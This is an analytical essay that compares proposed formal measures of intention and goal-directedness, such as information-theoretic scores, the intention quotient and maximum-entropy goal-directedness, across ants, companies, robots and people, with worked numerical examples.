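Faults can also look like control. Suppose a lamp has a loose wire, so it matches its switch only seven times in eight, and the switch is on half the time. The lamp is dark half the time overall, but only one time in eight when the switch is on. Each time it stays dark with the switch on, it scores 2 bits, the same as the person who ignores the bill.

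*From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) discusses a similar idea of control as resilience, in which an agent has more control if they would still do what they intended despite more obstacles. This excludes the lamp, but only by referring to what the agent intended.

The total also depends on how the observer divides up events. If the sight and smell of a cake each cut the probability that a person walks past it from 0.5 to 0.125, walking past adds 4 bits to the total, although there is only one cake. A longer record also has more events to add up, so it will usually give a higher score.

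### Memory

People often carry out an intention some time after forming it, so they have to remember what to do and when. An observer can't see this memory directly. Pandžić and colleagues instead measure how much an agent's past actions reveal about its next one:

Memory = I(all past actions; next action)

They give this measure a central role as a stand-in for commitment and the pursuit of a goal. Someone who has bought flour, eggs and sugar is probably about to bake, even if nothing in the room shows it.

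Habits also produce regular series of actions. Pandžić and colleagues expect that events in the surroundings will predict a habitual action well, whereas an intentional agent's past actions should help predict what it does even when its surroundings don't. They acknowledge that this view of habits is contested.

But past actions can predict the next one without any memory of an intention. For example, a light that switches on and off every second is perfectly predictable from its past actions. An intention can also have no effect on earlier actions, as when a dieter decides in the morning to skip dessert and does nothing about it until the menu arrives.

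### Endogeny

Pandžić and colleagues call an action endogenous if it comes from the agent, and exogenous if something outside controls it. They accept that their method can't show that an agent selected an action internally. They therefore require only that no single event is much use for predicting the next action, once we know the previous one:

I(next action; single event | previous action) ≈ 0, for every event

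A knee fails this condition if it jerks exactly when a hammer strikes it. If the hammer strikes at random in half the steps, knowing whether it strikes in a given step gives 1 bit of information about whether the knee jerks, which removes all uncertainty.

A driver at a traffic light also fails this test. Bonicalzi and Haggard describe Mary, who is driving home from work and presses the accelerator when the light turns green. She is responding to a single external cue, but she is also acting voluntarily to get home. If the light is green at random in half the time steps and Mary goes exactly when it is green, the light gives 1 bit of information about her action, as the hammer does about the knee.

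If Mary's real action is driving home, and pressing the accelerator is only a part of it, then the observer has to group movements into larger actions before measuring anything. This seems hard to do for an unfamiliar agent unless the observer already knows what the agent is trying to do.

Bonicalzi and Haggard consider an action more autonomous the more information the agent has to supply. If the traffic light breaks, Mary has to decide for herself when it is safe to go, so she acts more autonomously. This notion of autonomy seems closer to Pandžić and colleagues' conflict measure than to endogeny, because it concerns what the events leave undecided.

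The brain research behind endogeny is also less clear than the contrast suggests. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* tested Brass and Haggard's model by combining results from many brain-imaging studies. The regions involved in intentional action were also active during movements made in response to conditions, which the analysis counts as non-intentional. *Medial frontal cortex* points out that when researchers ask people in a scanner to choose freely, they implicitly ask them to choose at random. The brain activity may then come from people reviewing their last few moves, in which case some of the evidence about "free" action is evidence about people trying to act randomly.

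Researchers can measure the origin of an action more directly if they can look inside the agent. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) does this for simulated agents that evolved to sort objects they perceive, measuring how much of the cause of each movement lies in the agent's sensors and how much in the hidden parts of its artificial brain. Pandžić and colleagues can't use this method because they want to leave out the agent's internal workings.

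### Pattern complexity

An agent that ignored its surroundings would score very well on endogeny alone, so Pandžić and colleagues also look for synergy, which is information that several events give together but not separately.

The standard example is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works the same way if it is on when exactly one switch is up. If people set both switches at random, either switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the light, while both together give 1 bit.

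Pandžić and colleagues take their measure from Griffith and Koch's *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012):

Complexity = I(all events together; next action) − union information

Union information is what the events reveal about the action when taken one at a time, counting any overlap only once. To find it, we consider every probability distribution that preserves the real relation between each single event and the action, and choose the one under which all the events together reveal the least about the action. For the staircase light, this minimum is 0 bits, so the light's complexity is 1 bit.

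Suppose a person follows an ordinary plan, lighting the fire exactly when the room is cold and they are staying in. Each condition holds on half of all evenings, independently of the other. Together the two facts give 0.81 bits of information about whether the person lights the fire. Each fact alone gives 0.31 bits, and the union information is also 0.31 bits, so the complexity is 0.5 bits, half that of the staircase light. The person also fails the endogeny condition, because knowing that the room is warm is enough to tell that they won't light the fire.

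The scores also depend on how the observer describes events. If the observer of the staircase light records only whether the switches match, this single event predicts the light perfectly. The light then fails the endogeny condition and its complexity falls to 0, although the light itself has not changed. Pandžić and colleagues' measures are therefore open to an objection similar to the one they make to Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering agents*, that the goals it ascribes depend on which variables someone chooses to analyse.

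Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure synergy. *A Measure of Synergy based on Union Information* (2024) compares several measures, which all give 1 bit for XOR but differ in other cases. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) criticises Griffith and Koch's measure because adding a variable to what is being predicted can raise the synergy by any amount. With that measure, an observer who recorded which hand lit the fire, as well as whether someone lit it, might therefore find much more synergy.

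### The measures applied to simple systems

Pandžić and colleagues don't calculate scores for particular systems. The scores below come from applying their formulas to five invented cases. The endogeny column shows how many bits the most informative single event gives about the next action, so an intentional action should have a value near 0.

| System | Conflict | Control | Memory | Endogeny | Complexity |
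|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee that jerks when a hammer strikes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who picks one of six actions with a die | 2.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light that blinks on and off every second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who follows a four-step plan | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Staircase light with two switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The knee has the score it should have, since it fails on everything.

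The die-thrower has the highest conflict in the table and meets the endogeny condition perfectly, because nothing in the surroundings predicts how a fair die will land. Pandžić and colleagues use a similar case to show that conflict alone isn't enough for intention. They add that the person might have a higher-level intention to be surprised, but a person with that intention and a machine with a random number generator would have the same scores.

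The blinking light does better, failing only on control and complexity. An observer who doesn't know when it started has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will be on, and knowing its last state removes all of that uncertainty. The light therefore has the most conflict and memory possible for a system with two actions, and no outside event predicts it.

The plan in the table is to fetch wood, stack it, light it and sit down, repeatedly, whatever else happens. This person scores higher than the blinking light only because the plan has four steps instead of two. A light that cycled through four colours would get the same scores as the person. If the observer also records whether there is wood in the fireplace, the person's conflict score falls, because stacked wood shows that the next step is to light it.

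A person who adapted the plan to the weather and to interruptions would probably score better on control and complexity. But then the adapting separates the person from the light, and the memory measure, which Pandžić and colleagues treat as the main sign of a goal, doesn't help distinguish them.

### Combining the measures

Pandžić and colleagues define intentional action as the region of a five-dimensional space where conflict, control, memory and complexity are high and no single event predicts the next action. They say no feature is sufficient alone and that intention comes in degrees, as criminal law recognises degrees of intent. They don't say where the region begins, how to weigh one measure against another, or whether an action can be intentional if it fails one condition completely.

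If all five conditions are necessary, Mary's pressing the accelerator at a green light isn't intentional, because it fails endogeny. If an action can be intentional without meeting all five, there has to be a reason why failing endogeny doesn't disqualify Mary's action but failing control and complexity disqualifies the blinking light's.

Conflict and complexity also limit each other when we measure them over the same events. Conflict and the information that the events give about the action always add up to H(A), the action's total entropy. Complexity is part of this information, so for a choice between two actions, conflict and complexity can't add up to more than 1 bit. If a complex pattern fully determines an agent's actions, the agent has no conflict.

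Control and endogeny are compatible mainly when distractions are rare. Suppose an event cuts the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.125, as the $20 bill did. If the event happens once in a thousand steps, it gives only about 0.0005 bits of information about the action on average, so the agent meets the endogeny condition. If the event happens in half the steps and the action has a probability of 0.875 in the other half, it gives about 0.46 bits, and the agent does not meet the condition. Someone who works in a noisy office and often resists interruptions may therefore look less intentional than someone who works in a quiet one.

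A simple device can also score on all five measures. Suppose a lamp tosses a coin every second. On heads, it follows the staircase rule for two switches that someone sets at random. On tails, it stays as it was. Its conflict is 0.81 bits, its memory is 0.19 bits, and its complexity is at least 0.19 bits. Neither switch alone predicts the lamp's state. If a rare drop in voltage usually puts the lamp out, the lamp also scores on control whenever it stays lit.

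Pandžić and colleagues could exclude this lamp by requiring higher scores, but they would need a way to choose the thresholds. The obvious way is to measure actions that people already agree are intentional, and most of these are human actions.

### Whether the measures show what an agent intends

The five measures relate an action to earlier events and earlier actions, but not to its effects, and they contain no term for an aim. The heat and light from a fire, for example, count only as events that might influence what the agent does next.

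The scores also stay the same if we relabel the actions. Suppose one person lights a fire whenever the room is cold, and another puts the fire out whenever the room is cold. If the first person lights it with the same probabilities as the second puts it out, all their scores are the same, although one seems to want warmth and the other doesn't. Timme and Lapish make a related point about neurons: we can't tell from two neurons sharing 0.05 bits of information whether one excites or inhibits the other.

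The measures therefore show at most that an agent intends something. Pandžić and colleagues suggest that interactions among more than two events might help distinguish types of goal, but they leave the question open.

The measures may not show which of an agent's actions are intentional. Control concerns particular events, but the other four measures are averages over the whole series. If a record mixes a person's signatures with their sneezes, each of those four, such as conflict or memory, has a single value for the whole mixture. The observer would have to sort the signatures from the sneezes beforehand to get a separate value for each.

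### The cost of assuming stationarity

Pandžić and colleagues assume that events and actions come from a stationary distribution, which means that their probabilities don't change over time. Without an assumption like this, an observer couldn't combine observations from different times to estimate the probabilities. Timme and Lapish warn that this assumption fails if, for example, an animal becomes full during an experiment and loses interest in food.

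Intentions often cause this kind of change, because people form them, drop them, and stop once they have what they wanted. Suppose someone smokes every evening for six months, then decides to stop and does not smoke for the rest of the year. Over the whole year, they smoke on half of all evenings, which gives a conflict score of 1 bit if nothing else in the record changes. Whether they smoked one evening nearly always predicts whether they smoke the next, so the memory score is almost 1 bit too. But within each half of the year, both scores are 0, so the high scores come entirely from pooling the two periods. The decision to stop is the most obviously intentional event in the record, yet it appears only as the point where the assumption fails.

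One alternative is to compare the same moment across many repeated trials. Researchers can do this with a simulated agent by restarting it thousands of times, but not with a person's first decision to give up smoking, which happens only once.

The measures also need a lot of data. Timme and Lapish say there is no agreed standard for how much is enough, but more than ten observations for each possible combination of values is ideal. Ten yes/no events and six possible actions have 2¹⁰ × 6 = 6,144 combinations, so an observer would want over 61,000 observations to measure conflict. Measuring memory is harder because, with six actions, the number of possible histories grows sixfold with each step. A four-step history and the action that follows it have 7,776 combinations.

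Too little data can reverse the result. If every combination of events occurs only once in the record, each one appears to determine the action. The die-thrower would then have an estimated conflict of 0, the same as the knee.

### Predictions without data

Nobody seems to have used the five measures together on any data yet. Pandžić and colleagues say their account "lacks empirical validation" and plan to test it first on artificial agents in simple environments. They presented the paper at a 2026 artificial life conference. It belongs to the project Empowering Human Intentions, whose publication list includes no later study that applies the measures.

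They do predict how four kinds of agent will score:

| Measure | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory, endogeny and complexity (the same prediction for each) | Low | Low | Medium | High |

In this table, high endogeny means single events reveal little. A model-based agent, unlike a model-free one, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

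One of these predictions doesn't fit the formula. A random agent's actions are independent of every event, so the formula gives it the highest possible endogeny, not a low one. Pandžić and colleagues may think endogeny also requires the action to come from some organised process in the agent, but their measure doesn't include this.

The predicted difference between model-free and model-based agents may also disappear with training. In a simple task, both may learn to take the best action in every situation, so they would behave the same way and have the same five scores. If each situation has only one best action and the observer records the whole situation, both agents would have a conflict score of 0, although the score predicted in the table is medium. An experiment could still find differences while the agents are learning, but the probabilities of their actions would be changing, so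 the assumption of a stationary distribution would not hold.

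## Comparing different kinds of agents

Pandžić and colleagues leave beliefs and goals out of their five measures so that the same measures can cover an insect, a person and a computer program. Wanting to compare agents as different as these is the main reason for preferring a structural account. The argument has three steps:

1. To say that one agent intends an outcome more than another does, or just as much, we have to apply the same criterion to both.
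2. Internal representations can't provide this criterion, because they differ in kind between agents, some agents may have none, and we often can't read them.
3. So the criterion has to refer only to what lies outside the agents, such as their actions, the effects of those actions and the surroundings.

The first step seems right. If our evidence that a person intends to get sugar were that they tell us so, and our evidence that an ant does were that it gets round barriers, we would have two findings but no comparison. The comparison is also useful for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Pandžić and colleagues think that work on alignment mostly assumes that the things to align are the intentions of people and AI systems. This makes sense only if both have intentions of a comparable sort.

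Different kinds of agents illustrate every difficulty in the second step. Some programs store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) that one can find out what such a program intends by reading its code, but that a machine-learned system has no explicit intentions to read. A company's plans may be in the minutes of a board meeting. An ant colony may have no plans anywhere, and Singh notes in *Group Intentions* (1990) that the ants may not even be aware of being in a group. We don't know much about people's internal physical states either, yet Singh's later chapter *Intentions* points out that we use the concept of intention to understand and predict each other very successfully.

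The observer can also bias the comparison. Pandžić and colleagues cite a hypothesis that people recognise intentions partly through similarity to themselves. If so, people might see intentions in a robot with a face and miss them in an ant colony. This is a good reason to want a criterion that doesn't depend on how similar an agent seems to us, but such a criterion could still be based partly on internal representations.

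### Defining representations by their function

The problem with the argument is that we can define a representation by the role it plays in the agent, rather than by what it is made of. List and Pettit use a functional definition of this kind for group agents. For example, a state of a company might represent falling sales if it usually arises when sales fall and leads the company to act in ways that suit falling sales. The state could be a line in a report for a company, a pattern of firing neurons in a shopkeeper, or a number in a program.

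This definition applies unchanged to every kind of agent, even if their representations differ in kind, so it is as universal as a structural one. An agent without any representations can still be compared with the others, and the result is that it fails the criterion.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Biehl, Virgo and others that defines agency in a very simple kind of machine by whether one can interpret its internal state as beliefs about hidden features of its surroundings. Singh also wants to define belief by an agent's actions and internal structure, so that he can ascribe it objectively to very different systems. Wanting a definition that applies to all kinds of agents is therefore not, by itself, a reason to leave out internal representations.

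A defender of a structural account could reply that a functional role is itself a set of relations, but some of these relations hold between states inside the agent. A functional definition can therefore treat two programs differently even if they always make the same moves, for example if one looks up its moves in a table and the other works out the consequences of each move.

The defender could also argue that we often can't read an agent's representations. This is true, but we can apply the same criterion using different instruments. We measure a room's temperature with a thermometer and a star's by its light. Similarly, we could use people's reports, companies' minutes and experiments on a network's internal activity as evidence about the same functional condition. The difficulty of reading representations therefore supports the evidential claim but gives little support to the constitutive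 claim, because intention could consist in something that is hard to observe.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose a measure for this kind of evidence. They want to find out, after an autonomous system has caused harm, whether it acted as if it intended to. They describe the situation as a Markov decision process, which is a list of states and actions with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a given state and outcome, they then calculate three probabilities:

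- P, the probability that the agent will reach the outcome by following its policy.
- P_max, the highest probability that any available policy would give.
- P_min, the lowest probability that any available policy would give.

From these they define two measures:

Intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Scope of agency = P_max − P_min

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as it can to reach the outcome and 0 if it does as little as it can. If the scope is 0, the formula divides by zero and the quotient is undefined, which is reasonable because nothing the agent does would make a difference. The quotient stays between 0 and 1 only if the agent's own policy is among those compared. Cano Córdoba and colleagues sometimes restrict the comparison, for example by leaving out cars that stop when nobody is near. A car that did stop when nobody was near could then get a negative quotient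 for hitting someone.

Suppose two agents both have a quotient of 0.8:

| | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Agent's probability | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second agent | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The agents score equally because each achieves four fifths of the increase that was open to it. They can still differ in how likely they are to succeed and in how much difference they make. The first raises the probability by 0.4 above the minimum, and the second by 0.8. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, treats the quotient as the amount of evidence for intention and the scope as the level of confidence in it. On this reading, we have the same amount of evidence about both agents but should be more confident about the second.

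The equal score also doesn't mean that the two agents want the outcome equally. According to Cano Córdoba, an agent that intends an outcome may fall short of the best policy because its training ended too early, because it is balancing several goals, or because it learned in an environment slightly different from the real one. The first agent might want only this outcome but lack skill, while the second is skilful but also wants to save energy.

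#### Several states

To assess a whole series of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients and give more weight to states with more scope. Since each quotient multiplied by its scope is just P − P_min, this simplifies to:

Quotient for a series = sum of (P − P_min) / sum of (P_max − P_min)

The weighting helps to separate aims from by-products. Suppose a person lights a fire at home whenever it is cold, and cold nights, cold days, mild nights and mild days are equally common. Only the cold occasions have any scope for warmth, because the room is warm in mild weather anyway. The person lights the fire on all of them, so the quotient for warmth is 1. Only the nights have any scope for light. The person lights the fire on cold nights but not on mild ones, so the quotient for light is 0.5, the same as if they had decided by tossing a coin. If we had looked only at cold nights,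 both quotients would have been 1.

#### A car and a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road while a parked truck blocks the view. If the average scope is at least 0.5, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

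In the original accident, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The researchers then generated similar scenarios by changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, and they concluded that there was evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

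They also compared this car with two others. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which counts as evidence that it did not intend to hit anyone. The other had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the result was still inconclusive.

The conclusion about the first car relies mostly on hypothetical accidents. In the actual accident, the car's decisions could change the probability of a collision by only 0.18 on average. The method therefore seems to measure what the car's policy tends to do more than what explains this collision, though that tendency may be useful to know.

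A high quotient for a collision also doesn't show that the collision was the aim. A car that never brakes because it is trying to arrive quickly might get a similar score. To distinguish the two aims, we could add scenarios where the car has to slow down to hit the pedestrian, which only a car aiming for the collision would do.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

An agent can also get a high quotient without trying. Suppose eight of its ten actions are certain to bring about an outcome and the other two are certain not to. If it picks at random, it succeeds 80% of the time, so its quotient is 0.8 and its scope is 1.

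MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a random one. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score. For a given utility function, it works as follows:

1. List every average utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each one, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. This avoids assuming anything else about the agent.
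3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Measure how much better it predicts this than a policy that gives every action the same probability.

In symbols, if π is the agent's policy, π′ is one of the policies from the second step and n is the number of actions, the score for one decision is:

max over π′ of the average, under π, of [log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n)]

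For several decisions, one adds up the terms in the brackets before taking the average and the maximum.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor assigns 80% probability to the mouse moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

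The table below applies both approaches to invented agents that each make one choice. The first two rows give one possible set of details for the pair of agents with a quotient of 0.8.

| Agent | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, which succeed with probability 0.1 and 0.6; picks the better one 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Two actions, one of which always succeeds and one never; picks the better one 80% of the time | 0.8 | 1 | 0.19 |
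| Ten actions, eight of which succeed; picks at random | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten actions, eight of which succeed; always picks the same successful one | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Ten actions, one of which succeeds; always picks it | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Two actions, one of which succeeds; always picks the other | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

Goal-directedness is better than the quotient at distinguishing effort from luck. The agent that picks at random scores 0, and finding the only successful action out of ten scores much higher than finding one of eight successful ones. But goal-directedness ignores the size of an agent's scope unless that scope is zero. The first two agents would still both score 0.19 if the first agent's actions succeeded with probability 0.500 and 0.501. If the probabilities were equal, the first agent's score would drop to 0, because an agent can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect,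 as MacDermott and colleagues prove.

The last row looks odd because an agent that always avoids the outcome scores as goal-directed as one that always achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. They also suggest giving a negative score to agents that do worse than random, which would show whether an agent aims at an outcome or away from it.

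Scores are also hard to compare across different kinds of agents because they grow with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten perfect choices between left and right scores 6.93, ten times as much as after one choice, although its aim hasn't changed. An ant that we watch for an hour could therefore easily outscore a board of directors that meets four times a year. Dividing by the number of decisions helps, but the result still depends on how many actions the observer lists for each decision.

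The score also falls when an aim is easy to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid with a cliff, wind and a goal square. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, an agent following the best policy scored lower for the actual goal, because more policies did well. When they instead let the algorithm search for the utility function that gave the highest score, the score stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. The search may therefore ascribe a narrower aim than the agent has.

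### An ant colony, a company and a learned policy

Singh's definition of group intention tries to cover individuals and groups of any kind. A group intends an outcome if it has a strategy that leads to the outcome. A strategy describes behaviour abstractly, as conditions to bring about or wait for, with steps such as "if" and "while". It leads to an outcome if the outcome occurs whenever the group carries out the strategy successfully. A group has a strategy if each member has its own part of it.

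In the basic version, the members don't have to know about the strategy or each other. Earlier theories required mutual belief, in which all members believe that they share the intention, believe that the others believe this, and so on without end. Singh objects that members can't establish mutual belief if their messages may not arrive. The requirement would also be strange for a group of one, whose member would need endless beliefs about their own intention.

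Singh's main example is a game in which four blue agents chase a red one on a grid and win by surrounding it. One blue agent tries to get above the red one, another below it, and the other two to its left and right. Each blue agent intends only to reach its own place, but the group intends to win.

We can apply the same definition to three very different agents:

| | Ant colony | Company | Robot with a learned policy |
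|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Ants | Employees and departments | The robot alone |
| Strategy | Search until you find sugar or a trail, carry sugar home and leave a trail | Some design a product, some make it and some sell it | While the battery is low, head for the charger |
| Intended outcome | Sugar in the nest | The product on sale | A charged battery |

No ant needs to aim at feeding the colony, and no employee needs to know the whole plan. The robot counts as a group of one, with the same intentions it has as an individual. Nobody wrote its strategy down, but Singh allows a strategy to simply result from how an agent is built. So the definition gives the same verdict for all three without comparing their representations.

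The definition is only partly structural, though. A group's strategy depends on its members' strategies, but the model simply assigns each individual a strategy. Singh says this part of the definition concerns internal states. An observer must therefore examine an ant, or infer its strategy from its behavior, to say that it has the strategy in the table.

The definition also ascribes too many intentions. If the ants succeed, the sugar leaves the plate, so by this definition the colony intends that too. Singh's formula doesn't require the group to make a difference to the outcome. The sun will rise whatever the ants do, so it rises whenever they carry out their strategy, and by the formula the colony intends the sunrise. Scope of agency would exclude this, because the ants cannot affect the sun.

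Singh offers a stricter definition, which adds a record of what each strategy is for. The colony then no longer counts as intending the sunrise, but only because the definition assumes what a structural account is supposed to explain. Without the record, the definition faces Scheffler's objection that several outcomes may fit the same behaviour. *Intentions* gives the example of someone who intends to have an operation but not to spend a day in hospital, even if having the operation entails spending the day there.

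Organisations whose members disagree pose a further problem. Singh says that spies in an army may not affect its intentions much. But he also derives from the basic definition that a group intends whatever any of its members intends, because each member's strategy is part of the group's. On this definition, if a spy has a strategy that leads to the enemy getting the army's plans, the army intends the enemy to get them, and a company intends its employees' thefts. A defender of the definition could count only the strategies that members follow as part of their job, but would then need a way to identify these.

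We could instead calculate an intention quotient for each of the three. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat everyone except the agent as part of the environment and leave shared intentions to future work, but their formula still lets us count the whole colony as one agent. Finding the probabilities is harder, because it requires a correct model of the environment and the agent's policy. The robot's developers can run its policy in a simulator as often as they like, and a biologist can give an ant colony the same task many times. But a company launches a particular product only once, so its highest and lowest probabilities would be mostly guesses. Measuring goal-directedness doesn't avoid this problem, because MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running various policies in the environment and can't work from records alone.

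### What the comparison takes from the observer

Even with perfect data, the scores depend on several choices that the formulas don't settle.

The quotient depends on which actions the observer counts as available. Suppose a company has a 0.5 chance of launching a product within a year. If its other options range from 0.1 to 0.6, its quotient is 0.8. If the observer then notices that the company could have raised its chance to 0.9 by borrowing money, the quotient falls to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. By the thresholds used for the car, the verdict changes from evidence of intentional behaviour to not enough evidence, although the company has done nothing different. The observer is using their own list of options in place of the company's, which may not have included a loan.

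Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate the probability of ever reaching an outcome. An ant that wanders at random in a closed box, modelled as a grid of squares, will eventually reach every square with probability 1. It could also have stayed still, so the minimum probability for any square other than its own is 0, and its quotient for each of those squares is 1. Now suppose the ant has only ten minutes. If the best route would certainly reach a square containing sugar in that time, but the ant has a 0.2 chance of reaching it, its quotient for that square is 0.2.

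MacDermott and colleagues show that if an agent can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's events as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant aim without looking arbitrarily far ahead, but may then be unable to tell the distant aim from the nearer one.

The goals and intentions we attribute to an agent depend on the variables we use to describe it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a language model which always gives the same answer to the same prompt has the highest possible goal-directedness towards its own text. That score doesn't show what the text is for. In Singh's game, a coarse description of a blue agent's strategy is "get above the red agent", and a more detailed one is "move vertically before moving sideways if far above". Under the detailed description, the agent can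 also intend to move down first.

An observer can treat each ant as an agent, or treat only the colony as one. Where the observer draws this boundary affects other measures too. When a person throws a die to choose an action, their actions are unpredictable if we count the die as part of them, and their conflict score is 2.58 bits. If we count the die as part of the surroundings, it fully determines what they do, and the score falls to 0.

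Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from a definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that we can't tell whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a commitment of our own:

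- **Separateness** requires a boundary. If a person uses a stick to feel their way, the stick may or may not be part of them.
- **Being the source of an action** requires a choice of causal variables. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, whose method for discovering agents can find one with some variables and none with others.
- **Having a goal** requires a principle for excluding trivial goals. Otherwise, a broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
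- **Adapting** requires a decision about which changes count. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its actions is enough. It doesn't if we require it to respond differently to the same situation over time.

They call this set of four commitments a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They have not yet formally defined a frame or proved the claim.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. The examples show that we have to choose a frame, but some frames may still be better than others. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could prefer frames that help us predict or explain a system, but they leave open which principle is right.

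Still, frame dependence weakens the argument from comparability. Speed in physics is also relative to a frame, but there is a rule for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has such a rule for agency. We also can't use the same frame for every agent, because a boundary drawn around an ant can't also be a boundary around a company. So a formula that mentions no representations provides a single criterion only if it comes with a single rule for choosing boundaries, variables, actions and time spans for every kind of agent.

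Until there is such a rule, an observer can at least check whether a comparison holds when the frame changes. Suppose a colony's quotient for getting sugar stays between 0.85 and 0.95 under every reasonable frame, while the company's quotient for launching its product varies from 0.5 to 0.8. The colony then scores higher in every frame, though the size of the difference is unclear. If the ranges overlapped, the order would depend on the frame.

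Representational accounts face the same problem, since someone also has to decide where an agent ends and which of its states to examine. But representations may help us choose the variables. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding the algorithms inside a neural network might let us infer which variables it is goal-directed towards. Suppose there is a green light above the robot's charger. If the robot's network represents the charger's position but not the light, we have a reason to measure whether the robot reaches the charger. Someone using a structural account would have to look for that reason in the robot's behaviour, for example by moving the light to the other side of the room.

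## Agents with false beliefs

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about the world, so a mistaken agent is a hard test for a structural account. In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes some with tonic and drinks it, he intends to drink gin and does not intend to drink petrol. Structural tests that use the true causal model tend to get both wrong.

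### Looking for gin in the true causal model

Suppose the man can either drink from the bottle or leave it alone. Drinking from it causes him to swallow petrol and never causes him to swallow gin. Applying four of the structural tests to his choice gives these results:

| Test | Gin as the aim | Petrol as the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Compagno and Zennaro's requirement that the aim be a real effect | Excluded | Allowed |
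| Intention quotient | Undefined, with a scope of 0 | 1, with a scope of 1 |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | 0 | 0.69, the highest possible |
| Behavioural intention | Not found | Found |

In the last row, the man drinks petrol that he believes is gin. The behavioural definition considers only outcomes that the agent's policy produces, so drinking gin can't count as intended. To test whether he intended to drink petrol, we have to guarantee that he will drink some whatever he does. Suppose a friend is already pouring him a glass from the same bottle. He believes the glass contains gin, so he leaves the bottle alone. Guaranteeing the petrol has changed his policy, so the definition implies that he intended to drink petrol.

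The subjective definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the right answer, but only if we use the man's own causal model. Suppose gin is worth 5 to him and petrol −100. In his model, drinking from the bottle earns 5 and leaving it earns 0. If he were guaranteed gin anyway, leaving the bottle would also earn 5, so by the definition he intends to drink gin. In the true model, drinking earns −100, so leaving the bottle is better even without the guarantee, and by the definition he has no aim.

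Compagno remarks that a boulder rolling down a slope can miss a tree but can't fail to hit it, because a purely causal vocabulary doesn't include aiming or failing. He wants an account of intention to include them. But the table classifies a man who failed to get gin as a man who succeeded in getting petrol.

#### Many bottles

A defender could reply that one unlucky drink is too little evidence. Suppose the man drinks from every bottle with a gin label, and 99 in 100 of these contain gin. His quotient is 1 for both liquids, but his scope of agency is 0.99 for gin and 0.01 for petrol. An observer can therefore be confident that he intends to drink gin, but should conclude very little about whether he intends to drink petrol.

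Compagno would probably welcome this reply. He holds that we explain a particular action through a general model of why people do such things, and that peculiar cases where practical knowledge fails don't matter much. In extreme cases, he says, we are "simply unable to give meaning to the agent's behavior". That seems wrong about the drinker, since "he thought it was gin" explains his behaviour completely. But we can still use the general model to identify his aim correctly.

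Occasional errors also do little harm to the heater test. The drinker may well meet Compagno and Zennaro's assumption that the agent knows the true causal graph, because he knows that what he swallows depends on whether he drinks and on what is in the bottle. He is wrong only about the bottle's contents. But their definition also requires the agent to get such facts right, because the agent's rule responds to the value the aim would actually have had without the agent. They note that someone who misjudged that value might turn on a heater for no reason, and they leave such mistakes outside the paper's scope.

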